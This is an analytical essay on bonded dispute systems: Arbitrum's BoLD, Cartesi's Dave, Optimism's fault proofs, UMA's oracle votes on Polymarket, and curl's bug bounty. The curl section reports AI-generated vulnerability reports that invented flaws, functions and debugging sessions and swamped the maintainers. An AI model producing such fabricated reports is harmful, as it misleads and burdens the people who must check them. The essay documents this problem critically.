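BoLD, short for Bounded Liquidity Delay, replaced this system on Arbitrum One in early 2025 and opened disputes to anyone, as The Block's *offchain labs releases arbitrum bold on mainnet for permissionless validation* reported. Its main idea is to make each party commit to the whole history of the computation as well as its result. The party does this with a Merkle tree, which condenses a long list into one short fingerprint so that anyone can later prove what a particular entry was. Whenever the party states a midpoint, it must prove that the midpoint matches the fingerprint.

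An accomplice who supports the true history can then no longer give a false midpoint. The accomplice can still stay silent, but anyone else can make the next move, because each move has only one valid answer. The dispute is between histories, so it does not matter who defends them. Honest parties need to post only one bond between them on the true history, and they can build on each other's moves without trusting or knowing each other.

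All disputes run at once, and a claim wins when it has gone a total of one week without an unanswered challenge. An attacker can wait until the end of the first week to start a dispute, which may then take another week. The delay is therefore at most about 14 days, however many false claims the attacker posts, if the honest side can afford to keep answering.

A dispute on Arbitrum can cover up to 2⁶⁹ steps, so the histories are too long to fingerprint in full. The parties first find the block of transactions they disagree about, then a range of steps within it, and finally a single step. Each level requires its own bond. Posting a claim requires 3,600 ETH (ether, Ethereum's currency), and continuing the dispute at the two lower levels requires 555 and 79 ETH. The original proposal had one more level and challenge bonds of 1,000, 100 and 10 ETH, but a revision described in *AIP*, the proposal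 put to Arbitrum's token holders, reduced the total for challenge bonds by about 43%.

### What a week of delay costs

Arbitrum justifies the 3,600 ETH bond by the interest that users would lose in a delay. In October 2024 the rollup held about $3.4 billion. If everyone wanted to withdraw at once and could have earned 5% a year elsewhere, an extra week would cost them

$3.4 billion × 0.05 ÷ 52 ≈ $3.27 million

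The bond was worth about $9.2 million at the time. An attacker who sacrificed it to cause a week's delay would cost users about 35 cents for every dollar the attacker lost, a griefing factor of 0.35. This estimate errs on the high side by assuming that everyone wants to withdraw at once, which will rarely happen, but it counts only lost interest. Someone who needs the money to meet a debt could lose far more than a week's interest, and an attacker who has bet on the price of Arbitrum's token might make more from a panic than the bond is worth.

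Arbitrum's documentation still gave the same three bond amounts in December 2026, along with the 2024 calculation. In October 2026, *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) valued 3,600 ETH at about $9.8 million. At 5% interest, keeping that much money locked up costs $56 an hour, or about $490,000 a year.

### How rich must the defenders be?

The bonds also have to keep defenders from running out of money. If an attacker posts ten bonds at one level, the honest side may have to post ten at the next level down, where the attacker doesn't have to post any. The honest side can keep its costs below the attacker's only if the bond at each level is several times larger than the bond at the level below. Arbitrum's top bond is about 6.5 times the middle one, which is about 7 times the lowest.

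Arbitrum calculates that an attacker must spend $6.46 for every $1 the defenders spend, including transaction fees and assuming that Ethereum's fees are extremely high during the attack. At that ratio, defenders with $10 million could hold out against an attacker with up to $64.6 million. An attacker with more could exhaust the defenders' funds and get a false claim confirmed.

A ratio of 1,000 to 1 would be much safer, but each bond would have to be 1,000 times the one below it. Even if the lowest bond were only 1 ETH, the middle one would be 1,000 ETH and the top one a million. Arbitrum gives the same figure, then worth $2.56 billion, for the bond needed to open a dispute at that ratio, and rejects it as unreasonable.

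Few people have 3,600 ETH, so Arbitrum provides a contract through which strangers can pool their money for a bond without trusting each other. Small holders can then defend the rollup, but they still have to find each other and raise several million dollars before a deadline. Running a program that only watches for false claims requires no bond. In Arbitrum's documentation, Offchain Labs advises other chains to adopt BoLD but limit disputes to an approved list of participants, because it has tested the parameters only for Arbitrum One.

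### Dave's tournament

Cartesi, a competitor of Offchain Labs, resolves disputes through a tournament. In *Dave* (Nehab, Coutinho de Paula and Teixeira, 2024), claims again commit to a whole history, but the protocol sorts the surviving claims into small groups in each round instead of pitting them all against each other at once. The honest side therefore fights only a few disputes at a time, typically one, three or seven.

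In a tournament that eliminated half the claims in every round, 1,000 false claims would last about 10 rounds and a million would last about 20, so an attacker would have to spend 1,000 times as much to add ten rounds. Costs and delays in Dave also grow logarithmically with the number of false claims, but a single loss doesn't eliminate a claim. The honest side might lose a round because an attacker censored its moves, so Dave eliminates a claim only after it has failed too many times for censorship to be the explanation. This lets each round be much shorter than a week. Cartesi's previous design had to allow for a new week of censorship in every round.

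Nehab and colleagues calculate that Dave would settle a dispute in two to five challenge periods against any realistic number of false claims. Defenders would need ordinary hardware and a small bond (they suggest 3 ETH). Even an attacker with far more money could only lengthen the delay.

They criticize BoLD for excluding people who cannot afford its bonds, and for being insecure against an attacker with 6.5 times the defenders' resources. They also write that defenders need at least 13.4% of what the attacker is willing to lose, which does not quite fit. If the attacker spends $6.46 for every $1 of the defenders' money, the defenders need 1 ÷ 6.46, or 15.5%, of the attacker's spending. The likely explanation is that 13.4% is their share of what both sides spend together:

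1 ÷ (1 + 6.46) = 13.4%

Both percentages come from the same ratio, but only 15.5% matches the paper's wording. The mistake makes BoLD look slightly better than it is, so it does not suggest bias against a rival.

For Optimism, another family of rollups, the paper gives 51%, citing an analysis by Luca Donno of the rollup monitoring site L2BEAT. If that is also a share of both sides' spending, Optimism's defenders would have to spend slightly more than the attacker. Donno, who works for neither company, argues more generally in *Fraud proofs war* (2024) that exhaustion attacks undermine the promise that a single honest challenger can protect a rollup.

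### Arbitrum's reply

Shoup, a cryptographer who helped to design BoLD, objects in *Fraud Proof Protocols* that the comparison is unfair because Dave uses zero-knowledge proofs, which BoLD could use too. These proofs are short certificates that a computation was done correctly, and they take a lot of computation to produce but little to check. With them, a dispute can end at a whole block of transactions instead of a single instruction, and one level of bonds is enough.

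Shoup calculates what single-level BoLD would cost. Let T be the attacker's budget, B the bond, and P the defenders' cost of defeating one false claim. The attacker can afford T/B false claims, so the defenders need up to

C = (T/B) × P + B

A small bond lets the attacker post many claims, but a large one burdens defenders. For an attacker with funds T and a cost of P per false claim, the defenders' total C is lowest when the bond B = √(TP), which gives C = 2√(TP). If T is 3 million ETH and P is 1.3 ETH, the best bond is about 2,000 ETH, and defenders need about 4,000 ETH in all. The attacker would have to spend about 750 times as much as the defenders.

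Nehab and colleagues agree on this point, putting the defenders' share at 0.1% in a single-level version of BoLD. But they object that the bond would still be too high for most people and that defenders would need enormous computing power to produce so many proofs at once.

Shoup's main criticism of Dave is that an attacker can delay a dispute for too little money. By Shoup's calculation, one false claim leads to 21 rounds of 10 hours each, which is 1.75 days longer than the normal week, and eight false claims stretch the dispute to 12 days. Single-level BoLD would add only a few hours unless the attacker could also censor Ethereum. The harm from the extra 1.75 days depends on who is trying to withdraw. The figures below use Shoup's scenarios, with 5% interest and a single 3 ETH bond.

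| Withdrawals delayed on Arbitrum One | Interest lost | Griefing factor |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on the rollup, about 1 million ETH | 240 ETH | 80 |
| One very large withdrawal of 100,000 ETH | 24 ETH | 8 |
| An ordinary flow of 270 ETH an hour | 1.4 ETH | 0.5 |

So Dave's bond is more than sufficient on an ordinary day. Shoup worked out the two smaller scenarios after a reader asked about typical conditions, and conceded that setting a bond for the harder-to-measure harms was "murky territory". But an attacker can choose when to attack, and large withdrawals are visible in advance.

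Dave seems the better choice for a rollup whose honest users have little money, because they can recover from a delay but not from a theft. BoLD makes more sense for a rollup with rich defenders and billions of dollars that people may need quickly.

Shoup also suggests ways to avoid this trade-off, such as raising the bond with each rival claim, so that the first requires 1.3 ETH, the second 2.6 ETH and so on. An attacker who posts 100 false claims then needs about 6,600 ETH, while an honest party that comes last needs a bond of about 131 ETH, plus 130 ETH to defeat the false claims. If nobody attacks, the honest party's bond is only 1.3 ETH.

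Defenders can also stop playing the bisection game once it becomes more expensive than proving the entire claim. Shoup estimated in April 2025 that a zero-knowledge proof for an hour of Arbitrum's transactions would cost at most 0.8 ETH, with a generous safety margin. Defenders would switch to such a proof if they faced about ten false claims, so they would never need more than about 1.8 ETH, no matter how rich the attacker was. The bond could be as low as 0.16 ETH.

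A rollup that proved every claim this way would need no challenges, but Shoup put the cost at up to $14 million a year and warned that the proof software might contain errors. Proofs are nevertheless spreading. Brooks (2026) reports in *Base Azul Adds ZK Proofs to Ethereum Withdrawal Design* that Base's Azul upgrade uses them with secure hardware to allow withdrawals in about a day.

### Optimism's cheap first move

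OP Mainnet, the main Optimism rollup, requires a bond for each move in a dispute. According to L2BEAT's *OP Mainnet* page, the first bond is 0.08 ETH and each later one is about 9.5% larger than the one before. A dispute that goes through all 73 levels requires 691 ETH in total, including about 60 ETH for the last move.

This makes posting a claim affordable, but the honest side has to answer every false claim and every challenge at once, with bonds of about the same size as the attacker's. L2BEAT still considered the system open to resource-exhaustion attacks in November 2026. Claims also do not commit to a history, so an attacker can support the true result and then give false midpoints. Because winners receive the losers' entire bonds, an attacker who plays both sides of a dispute pays only transaction fees.

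Delay does less damage here than on Arbitrum because each claim is independent of the others. If an attacker delays one claim, users can withdraw using a later one, so the attacker has to keep disputing new claims to keep users waiting.

Optimism opened disputes to everyone in June 2024 but returned to an approved list in August because auditors had found bugs in the dispute software. Nobody had exploited the bugs, though some accounts suggest there was an attack. The developers fixed the bugs and reopened the system in September.

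No large delay attack on a live rollup had become public by December 2026, and one reader of Shoup's post complained that bisection games are "really not happening". This is partly because lists of approved participants kept strangers out for years, and an attack on Arbitrum now costs millions of dollars. On OP Mainnet, where the first bond costs a few hundred dollars at most, the lack of attacks suggests that few people want to spend money annoying others for no gain. The defences may still not hold against a rich attacker, because the ratios and delay limits come from calculations that no such attacker has tested.

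### Who checks when nothing is wrong?

All these protocols assume that at least one honest party is watching and able to act, but watching rarely earns anything. If everyone checks, nobody dares to post a false claim, so checking earns nothing. If people then stop checking, fraud becomes profitable again. Computer scientists call this the verifier's dilemma. Arbitrum cites a model by Akaki Mamageishvili and Edward Felten in which, without a reward for checking, no stable outcome has everyone behaving predictably, so validators check only some of the time and proposers sometimes cheat.

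Arbitrum refunds defenders' bonds and fees and pays them a bounty of 1% of what the attacker forfeits. If the attacker lost one 3,600 ETH bond, the bounty would be about $98,000 at the October 2026 price. Running a computer that checks the rollup costs about a dollar an hour. Someone with no money on Arbitrum who checked only for the bounty would break even if such a fraud occurred once every 11 years and nobody else shared the reward. To qualify for it, they would also have to post one of the lower-level bonds, which ties up more money.

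People with large sums on the rollup have a better reason to check, since they could lose everything, but each of them may leave the work to the others. *Looking for Attention* (2025) proposes questioning validators at random and penalizing those who have not been checking.

Anchuri and colleagues study a reward for everyone who proves that they ran the computation. The difficulty is the Sybil attack, because one operator can run it once and collect under many names. A newcomer has to pay for a computer, while an existing operator pays only for the extra proof. If the total reward does not shrink as more identities join, having one identity per operator is stable only when

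number of operators ≤ 1 + 2d/c

where d is the hourly cost of an extra identity and c is the cost of running the computer. On Arbitrum One they estimate d at $0.91 and c at $1, so the reward would support only two independent operators. Making the computation that each identity has to prove 16 times longer raises the limit to 29, but it also means that honest operators do much more work merely to show that they are separate.

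A reward that shrinks as more identities join can support 30 operators without the extra work. In one example, 30 operators with one identity each share $90 an hour. Each receives $3, pays $1.91 and keeps $1.09. But 15 operators with two identities each is also a stable outcome, and each operator then keeps $3.18. The rollup would pay the same $90 for half as many independent checkers, and no one could tell from the payments alone.

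### Collecting the reward for your own fraud

A reward for catching fraud can also end up with the fraudster. Suppose a protocol pays the forfeited bond to whoever first proves that a claim is false. A fraudster posts a false claim and waits. If an honest party challenges it, the fraudster uses a second account to get a challenge in first and recovers the bond. The honest party has paid for the checking and receives nothing. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) describes how malicious proposers can cut their losses and exploit competition between challengers, and suggests delaying rewards and having challengers submit sealed challenges that they reveal later.

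Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, ask more generally whether a reward scheme can ensure both that no honest challenger expects to lose money by challenging a fraud and that a fraudster who is caught loses at least a certain share of the bond. They show that paying only one winner either fails or becomes very expensive, depending on who controls the order of the challenges.

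If the fraudster sells the first place, an accomplice can outbid everyone, because the payment stays within the group. If an independent block builder sells it, competing challengers bid away nearly the whole reward, and the winner cannot recover the cost of checking the claim. A random draw can work, but each challenger has only a small chance of winning, so the reward must cover everyone's checking. If 100 challengers each spend $1,000 on checking and the winner spends another $5,000 on the dispute, the reward must be at least $105,000. With 1,000 challengers, it must exceed $1 million.

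Lee and colleagues propose paying every valid challenger an equal share, so that nobody gains by being first. The scheme works no matter who controls the order of challenges, but it is no cheaper than the random draw. If all 100 challengers also bear the $5,000 cost of the dispute, the payout must be at least $600,000, nearly six times what the random draw requires.

The protocol also has to destroy part of the bond, or the fraudster's accomplices could recover too much of it. Suppose 40 of the 100 challengers work for the fraudster, and the designers want a fraudster to lose at least 70% of the bond. With a bond of $800,000, the protocol pays out $600,000 and destroys the other $200,000. The accomplices recover $240,000, so the group loses $560,000, or 70% of the bond.

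Lee and colleagues stress that the bond need not grow as more honest challengers join, but in this example that holds only up to a total of 133 challengers. Beyond that, the accomplices' share falls below 30%, the whole bond is already going to challengers, and each new challenger requires a larger bond.

Lee and colleagues' first goal, protecting every honest challenger from a loss, is stricter than a rollup needs, because one willing challenger is enough to stop a fraud. An exchange with $50 million on the rollup would accept a $6,000 loss to protect it. Lee and colleagues reply that a system relying on such a party is secure only as long as one exists and is paying attention. Their model also has a single stage, unlike the bisection games in use.

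BoLD keeps the penalty but removes most of the reward. A fraudster who challenges their own claim can recover little more than the 1% bounty, because the rest goes to an address that Arbitrum's token holders control. Arbitrum gives a different reason for the low bounty, saying that a larger one would make honest parties waste resources racing each other to make each move. Anyone may defend the rollup, but defenders must prove their identity to the Arbitrum Foundation to collect the bounty.

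Zero-knowledge proofs could make it easier for a fraudster to collect the reward for challenging their own false claim. This applies where a single proof settles the whole dispute and the first challenger to submit one takes the reward. A proof takes time to produce, and honest challengers can start only after they see the claim. The fraudster already knows what is false about it and can have a proof ready before posting the claim.

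## What happens when bonded disputes turn on human judgement?

A program can settle a dispute over a rollup computation by rerunning it, but some disputes need human judgement. In July 2025, for example, the prediction market Polymarket had to settle whether Ukraine's president had worn a suit. Polymarket uses bonds as rollups do, but people decide any disputes that remain unresolved. These people can be mistaken, and some have bets on the answer, so an honest party can follow every rule and still lose its bond.

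### From a proposal to a vote

People on Polymarket trade tokens that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone then has to tell the blockchain what happened. Polymarket leaves this to UMA, an "optimistic oracle", meaning a service that supplies a blockchain with outside facts and accepts any answer that nobody disputes in time. Polymarket's documentation gives the steps:

1. A proposer posts an answer with a bond, typically $750.
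2. Anyone can dispute it within two hours by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the answer stands, and the proposer gets the bond back plus a reward.
3. A dispute cancels the proposal and opens a second round on the same terms.
4. If someone disputes the second proposal too, people argue the case on Discord, a chat service, for 24 to 48 hours. Holders of UMA's token then vote, which takes about another 48 hours.

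An undisputed market settles about two hours after the proposal, and a disputed one takes four to six days. In *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I* (2026), Nechepurenko counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals up to November 2025, or 1%.

UMA's voters stake tokens, and a larger stake carries more votes. They vote in secret and reveal their votes afterwards. According to UMA's *FAQs*, an answer needs 65% of the staked tokens to win, and anyone who votes for a losing answer or misses the vote loses 0.1% of their stake. UMA expects voters to choose the truth because each expects the others to choose it. But UMA penalises voters for disagreeing with the result, so a majority that gets the answer wrong loses nothing.

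In UMA, the winner of a dispute recovers their own bond and receives about half of the loser's. UMA keeps the rest to discourage proposers from disputing their own proposals, as *Setting Custom Bond and Liveness Parameters* explains.

A disputer with no bet on the market gains $375 or loses $750, so they need a two-thirds chance of winning to break even. A bet on the market can make disputing worthwhile at much lower odds. Suppose a trader will collect an extra $10,000 if the vote goes their way, and disputes both proposals to force that vote. The trader risks $1,500 in bonds to gain $10,750, so they break even with about a 12% chance of winning.

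Proposers need to be far more certain than disputers. The developer 0xkowloon writes in *Market Resolution* that Polymarket pays proposers rewards of between $5 and $750. For a $5 reward, a proposer who expects someone to dispute every mistake has to be right 99.3% of the time to break even.

### Forty disputes over one race

Denny Hamlin won a NASCAR race at 6:58 p.m. one Sunday in July 2025. A minute later, a trader called GeopoliticsWizard proposed answers for all 40 of Polymarket's contracts on the race, one for each driver, and posted $30,000 in bonds. NASCAR still had to inspect the cars and didn't confirm the result until 8:26. At 8:27, other users disputed all 40 proposals and posted another $30,000. The two sides had staked $60,000 on a market of about $10,000, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket $10k bet on NASCAR race turns to $60k dispute*.

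The proposed answers were accurate, but voters ruled unanimously that they had come too early. Under UMA's documentation, proposers were supposed to rely on an authoritative public source and did not have to wait for inspections. NASCAR's leaderboard already showed Hamlin as the winner without caveat. Domer, a user who publicized the case, complained that the disputers had flooded the Discord discussion and that the voters "did as they were told".

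CryptoSlate's figures for the payout are inconsistent. Its account gives the winning disputers "40 bonds ($40,000)" and UMA the remaining $20,000, but 40 bonds of $750 come to $30,000. Under the rule in Polymarket's guide to disputes, the disputers would recover their own $30,000 and receive half of the proposer's $30,000, or $45,000 in total, and UMA would keep $15,000.

UMA's rule for this version of its contract is slightly different, giving the winner half of what remains of the loser's bond after a fixed fee. If the fee was $250 per dispute, each winner received ($750 − $250) ÷ 2 = $250, and the totals match CryptoSlate's $40,000 and $20,000. CryptoSlate does not mention such a fee, so this is only a possible explanation. The proposer lost $30,000 in either case, while the disputers made $10,000 with the fee or $15,000 without it.

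The loss was so large because a single disagreement, over whether to wait for the inspection, applied to 40 separate contracts. PolymarketGuide's *Securing the Oracle* puts two proposers' combined losses at $32,250, or 43 bonds. According to PolymarketGuide's *Polymarket's Response*, UMA announced on July 25 that it was working with Polymarket on a way to combine the requests for linked contracts.

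The disputes were almost certainly not meant to correct the result, since NASCAR had just confirmed it, but the disputers could still win the bonds. UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) describes a similar practice, in which some users encouraged newcomers to submit bad proposals and then disputed those proposals for profit.

### Approved proposers, open disputes

Four days after that announcement, *UMIP-189* (Poettcker, 2025) proposed a new contract that would let Polymarket set the bond, the length of the challenge window and the list of allowed proposers. UMA's token holders approved it. Polymarket began enforcing a whitelist of proposers on September 5, but anyone could still dispute a proposal.

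UMA based its case for the whitelist on three months of proposals. The 37 addresses that qualified made 96% of them and were right 99.7% of the time, while all other addresses were right 85.8% of the time. At those rates, every 10,000 proposals would include about 29 errors from the qualifying addresses and about 57 from the others, so the others made about two-thirds of the errors with only 4% of the proposals.

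The bond evidently had not deterred these people. With a $5 reward and 85.8% accuracy, an outsider would lose about $102 per proposal on average if someone disputed every mistake. Some may have held winning tokens and wanted their money sooner, but UMA says many were new and did not understand the process.

UMA's *Managed Proposers Update* (2025) compares August, when anyone could propose, with the first month of the whitelist, September 5 to October 8. Incorrect proposals fell by 59% and disputes by 68%. If the whitelisted proposers had made everyone else's proposals too, and stayed as accurate as before, errors would have fallen by about 65%, so the reported 59% drop is plausible.

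It is still a before-and-after comparison by the organization that introduced the change, with no control group. The mix of markets may have changed between August and September, and publicity about the NASCAR losses may have made proposers more careful. The 99.7% is also somewhat inflated, because UMA selected the 37 addresses for their accuracy over the same three months.

Nechepurenko's figures, from public blockchain records, are consistent with an improvement but can't confirm it. On the new contract, 144 of 55,132 proposals (0.26%) were disputed, compared with 711 of 27,831 (2.6%) on an older one. But the two contracts handled different markets at different times, and the records don't show which requests had a whitelist. In September, 87 addresses made proposals through the new contract although UMA had approved only 37, so some must have proposed before enforcement began or in markets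 that remained open.

The first whitelist required at least 20 proposals in three months. UMA soon relaxed this to five proposals in six months with 95% accuracy, and the list grew to 156 addresses in October and 177 in November. A newcomer who makes exactly five proposals must get them all right, and someone who makes one mistake needs about 20 proposals to reach 95%. Newcomers can only build this record in markets without a whitelist, so their chance of getting in depends on how many markets Polymarket leaves open.

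Critics quoted in PolymarketGuide's *Criticisms* objected that most approved addresses were bots and that the rules favoured specialists. For example, a bot that reports sports scores could qualify to answer questions about politics. Nechepurenko found that proposing was concentrated, with a single address making 66% of the proposals on the new contract in September and 45% in November, though one person may control several addresses.

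### Are unclear rules to blame?

The number of disputes kept growing despite the whitelist. *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026) reports that more than 1,150 markets had gone to arbitration in 2026 by mid-May, more than in all of 2025. Polymarket was also growing quickly, so the share of proposals that were disputed may not have risen.

Critics of the whitelist had predicted this. They said badly written rules caused disputes, and that restricting proposals to people who knew UMA's precedents let Polymarket avoid the harder work of writing better rules. Several of the largest disputes support their argument. In June 2026, a market with $345 million in trading volume got stuck because traders disagreed about what made a peace deal with Iran "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody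 can agree*.

Another market that month was on whether the company Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, would sell any bitcoin by May 31. Strategy sold 32 bitcoin between May 26 and May 31 but disclosed the sale on June 1. Nobody disputed these facts, but the two sides disagreed about whether a sale counted if the public learned of it after the deadline. Polymarket told voters that it did not. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) describes the case. An experienced proposer would have had no better way of knowing the answer than a beginner.

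UMA replies that inexperienced proposers cause many disputes by answering wrongly or too soon. A representative of Risk Labs, the organization behind UMA, also argued that a list of about 40 proposers was large by the standards of other blockchain oracles. Good evidence supports the claim about early answers. Liu, Yang and colleagues classified 3,323 UMA votes in *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) and found that 54% ended in "Too early", 25% in "Yes", 19% in "No" and 2% in "Unknown".

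But whether a proposal is "too early" can also be a matter of interpretation. Liu and colleagues treat early proposals as harmless timing mistakes. By that standard, the NASCAR proposals would count as 40 such mistakes, even though the dispute was about what the rules required. The whitelist probably removed many careless proposals, which were the easy part of the problem, but disagreements about wording remain and involve some of the largest sums.

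### Voters with bets

Voters can gain much more from their bets than they can lose in penalties. Someone with $100,000 staked loses $100 for voting with the minority. If the same person holds tokens that will pay $10,000 when a false answer wins, voting for that answer is worthwhile as long as the vote raises its chance of winning by more than one percentage point.

Chepkova reports a Wall Street Journal analysis of blockchain data that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts and found that at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome of nearly one in five disputes. Barron's (2026) examined a random sample of 50 votes from a recent four-month period and found that some voters had live bets on the market in 36 of them. In every case, those voters voted the way they had bet.

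A person who sincerely believes the answer is "No" may bet on "No" and then vote for it, so these figures do not prove that anyone voted dishonestly. They do show that nobody can tell such a person apart from one who votes to protect a bet. A voter known as Scout, whom the group UMA.rocks removed over allegations of market manipulation, admitted to voting on markets while holding positions in them. Scout told the Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Traders have studied the rules and the evidence, and it is hard to see who else would do so for a small reward.

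A few large holders can also decide a vote together. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, found that five wallets controlled 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 controlled more than 65%, enough to pass any answer. Secret voting offers limited protection because voters can announce their choice. Barron's describes a market that seemed to move after a voter with about 10% of the vote announced support for "Yes" on Discord.

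UMA argues that corrupting a vote would destroy the value of the voters' own tokens, which they cannot withdraw for a week. It also says that an attacker would need to buy 65% of all UMA tokens. But the threshold applies to staked tokens, and large holders who already have them do not need to buy any. Liu and colleagues examined about 3,000 disputed markets and found 24 in which the possible gain from a false result exceeded the value of the tokens needed to control the vote.

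They also describe a vote that went wrong. In March 2025, a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April had about $7 million in trading volume. Someone proposed "Yes" when no qualifying deal existed. Others correctly disputed this, but the vote still went to "Yes". UMA's token vote cannot be appealed, so the disputers could not recover their bonds.

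### Disputing to delay a payout

A dispute costs little compared with the money it can hold up. If a market holds $10 million that could earn 5% a year elsewhere, a five-day delay costs its users about $6,850 in interest. An attacker who loses two $750 bonds to cause that delay has a griefing factor of about 4.6. Trading continues until the market settles, so winners who need cash sooner can sell their tokens at a discount.

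Continued trading also gives the losing side a reason to delay. If a dispute keeps the price of losing tokens at 3 cents instead of zero, someone who sells 100,000 of them receives $3,000, twice the cost of the two bonds.

Even so, the investigations by the Journal, Barron's and Nechepurenko identify no dispute filed purely to delay a payout. Blockchain records show when people filed disputes but not why. Nechepurenko found that once a second dispute began, the typical wait for settlement was between 2.8 and 3.7 days, depending on the contract. A trader who wanted only a delay would get it at that stage even if they lost the vote.

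### The system in late 2026

Polymarket now uses a data feed to automatically settle its markets on short-term price movements, so nobody can dispute the results. Other questions still go through UMA. In early December 2026, a market on whether bitcoin's creator would move any coins reached its final review after users challenged two "Yes" proposals, according to EconoTimes's *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review*. The whitelist also remains. Risk Labs manages it at its own discretion, according to UMA's *Default Proposer Whitelist*.

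*Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in 2026 alleges Polymarket's dispute process is open to manipulation. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, has called the process "messy" and indicated that improvements are coming. Kalshi, its main American rival, decides disputes itself under rules filed with a federal regulator, so its users have to trust the company rather than a token vote.

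Liu and colleagues propose keeping the vote but adding an appeal to a trusted reviewer, who could confiscate the stakes of people who voted for a false answer. The stakes behind each vote would have to match the money at risk. For example, if an attacker could gain $650,000, voters would have to stake $1 million, so that an attacker controlling 65% of the vote would risk losing $650,000. In simulations based on past disputes, rewards of less than $500 per market attracted enough voters in 99% of the markets that had sufficient stakes available.

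The proposal would have helped in the minerals case, where the evidence was clear, but it would not have settled the argument over Strategy's bitcoin sale. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that confiscating stakes makes no sense when a question has no single correct answer. They recommend clearer wording and timely clarifications to reduce ambiguity before a market settles.

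## Why did bug bounties fill with worthless reports, and what changed that?

Bug bounties also rely on human judgement, but they pay for correct reports and rarely require a bond, so reporters lose almost nothing when they are wrong. curl ran a bounty like this for more than five years before invented reports overwhelmed it in 2025. After the project stopped paying, the invented reports practically vanished within months, but its maintainers ended up with more work than before.

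### Why report a flaw without checking it?

In 2024, curl's bounty paid about $500 for a low-severity flaw, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one, according to Stenberg's *curl bug-bounty stats* (2024). Suppose a code scanner's finding has a 2% chance of being a low-severity flaw. Pasting it into a report takes a few minutes and earns $10 on average. The curl team would have to examine about 50 such reports to find one real flaw, which would take 75 to 600 hours at 1.5 to 12 hours per report.

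More accurate judges would not solve this, because a bounty hunter who files 50 unchecked reports can profit from any that happen to be valid, even if the engineers judge every one correctly. Someone who files a worthless lawsuit, by contrast, profits only if the court makes a mistake or the defendant pays to settle.

curl's bounty ran on HackerOne, a company that hosts such programmes. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes a report as "not applicable", which Stenberg considered a mild deterrent. It also gave reporters a reason to argue that the project should close the report as "informative" instead, which carries no penalty.

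For years this hardly mattered, because bad reports were easy to spot. Many came from people who had run a scanner on curl's website and complained that it exposed information, although the whole site was already in a public repository. The team could reject most of these within minutes.

Language models made bad reports harder to reject. In *The I in LLM stands for intelligence* (2024), Stenberg describes a report from December 2023 about a buffer overflow, a flaw that lets a program write past the end of a block of memory. The report was detailed and in good English, it proposed a fix, and its sender had a decent reputation on HackerOne. Stenberg read the code three times, found nothing wrong and asked where the overflow was. The sender gave several more invented answers, and Stenberg closed the report that afternoon.

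### Getting reporters to check first

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) treats invalid reports as an incentive problem. The reporter has to put in the effort of checking a finding, but much of the benefit goes to the organization, which would otherwise have to check it. The paper models the rules that platforms used to encourage more checking, such as requiring a minimum accuracy or limiting how many reports each person may file.

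A limit on reports works by making each one valuable. In the earlier scanner example, each finding has a 10% chance of being real, a real one earns $1,000, filing costs $5 and checking costs $50. Without a limit, filing everything unchecked earns the most. If each person may file only two reports a week, two unchecked ones earn $190 on average. Checking 20 findings first costs $1,000 and turns up two real flaws on average, and filing those leaves a profit of $990.

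But the same limit would delay a team that had found 30 real flaws, and a cheat with ten accounts could still file 20 reports a week. A minimum accuracy requirement is also crude, because some people can check their findings much more easily than others. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags therefore proposed a scheme that rewards validation and lets each reporter choose how much of it to do.

### How curl's bounty broke down

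curl opened its bounty in April 2019. By October 2024 it had received 477 reports, fewer than two a week. The team confirmed 73 of them (about 15%) as vulnerabilities and another 92 as ordinary bugs, while 311 were neither. It had paid $84,260 to 27 people, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had earned 25 of the 69 rewards. Stenberg called the programme an undisputed success, but warned that too many well-written false reports could act as a denial of service, since the team drops other work to deal with security reports.

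In 2025 the share of reports that were confirmed fell below 5%. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), Stenberg blames AI-generated reports, but also a decline in the quality of reports that people seemed to have written themselves, perhaps because AI had misled them too. Some reporters argued hard that their finding was critical but made no effort to fix it. One invented report, which Stenberg later showed in a talk, named a nonexistent function and included a made-up debugging session.

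The project asked reporters to disclose whether they had used AI, and it banned and publicly ridiculed people who sent invented reports, but the reports kept coming. Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 20, 2025*, counted twelve submissions on HackerOne in a week, none of them confirmed. The team received nine the following week and confirmed one, as Stenberg (2025) noted in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*. One report that week was 736 lines long.

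curl ended its bounty on January 31, 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards. It also left HackerOne and asked people to report flaws through GitHub, which hosts its code. Stenberg explained in *curl security moves again* (2026) that this move was a mistake, because GitHub emailed the full text of confidential reports and the team could not publish rejected reports or label the invented ones. On March 1 the project returned to HackerOne, still without rewards.

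### Better reports, and twice as many

The reports improved from March onwards. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, reported that 15% to 16% were confirmed, as high a rate as before the flood, with about twice as many reports as in 2025. By late spring, curl was receiving more than one a day. It disclosed a record 18 vulnerabilities with its June 24 release.

The maintainers then refused all vulnerability reports throughout July. According to Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* (2026), they felt relief within days and went back to reviewing new features and improving the documentation. The CVE programme had told them its rules require an answer within 72 hours for some critical flaws, but no such case came up. Customers with paid support contracts could still get help during the break, but no company bought a contract because of it.

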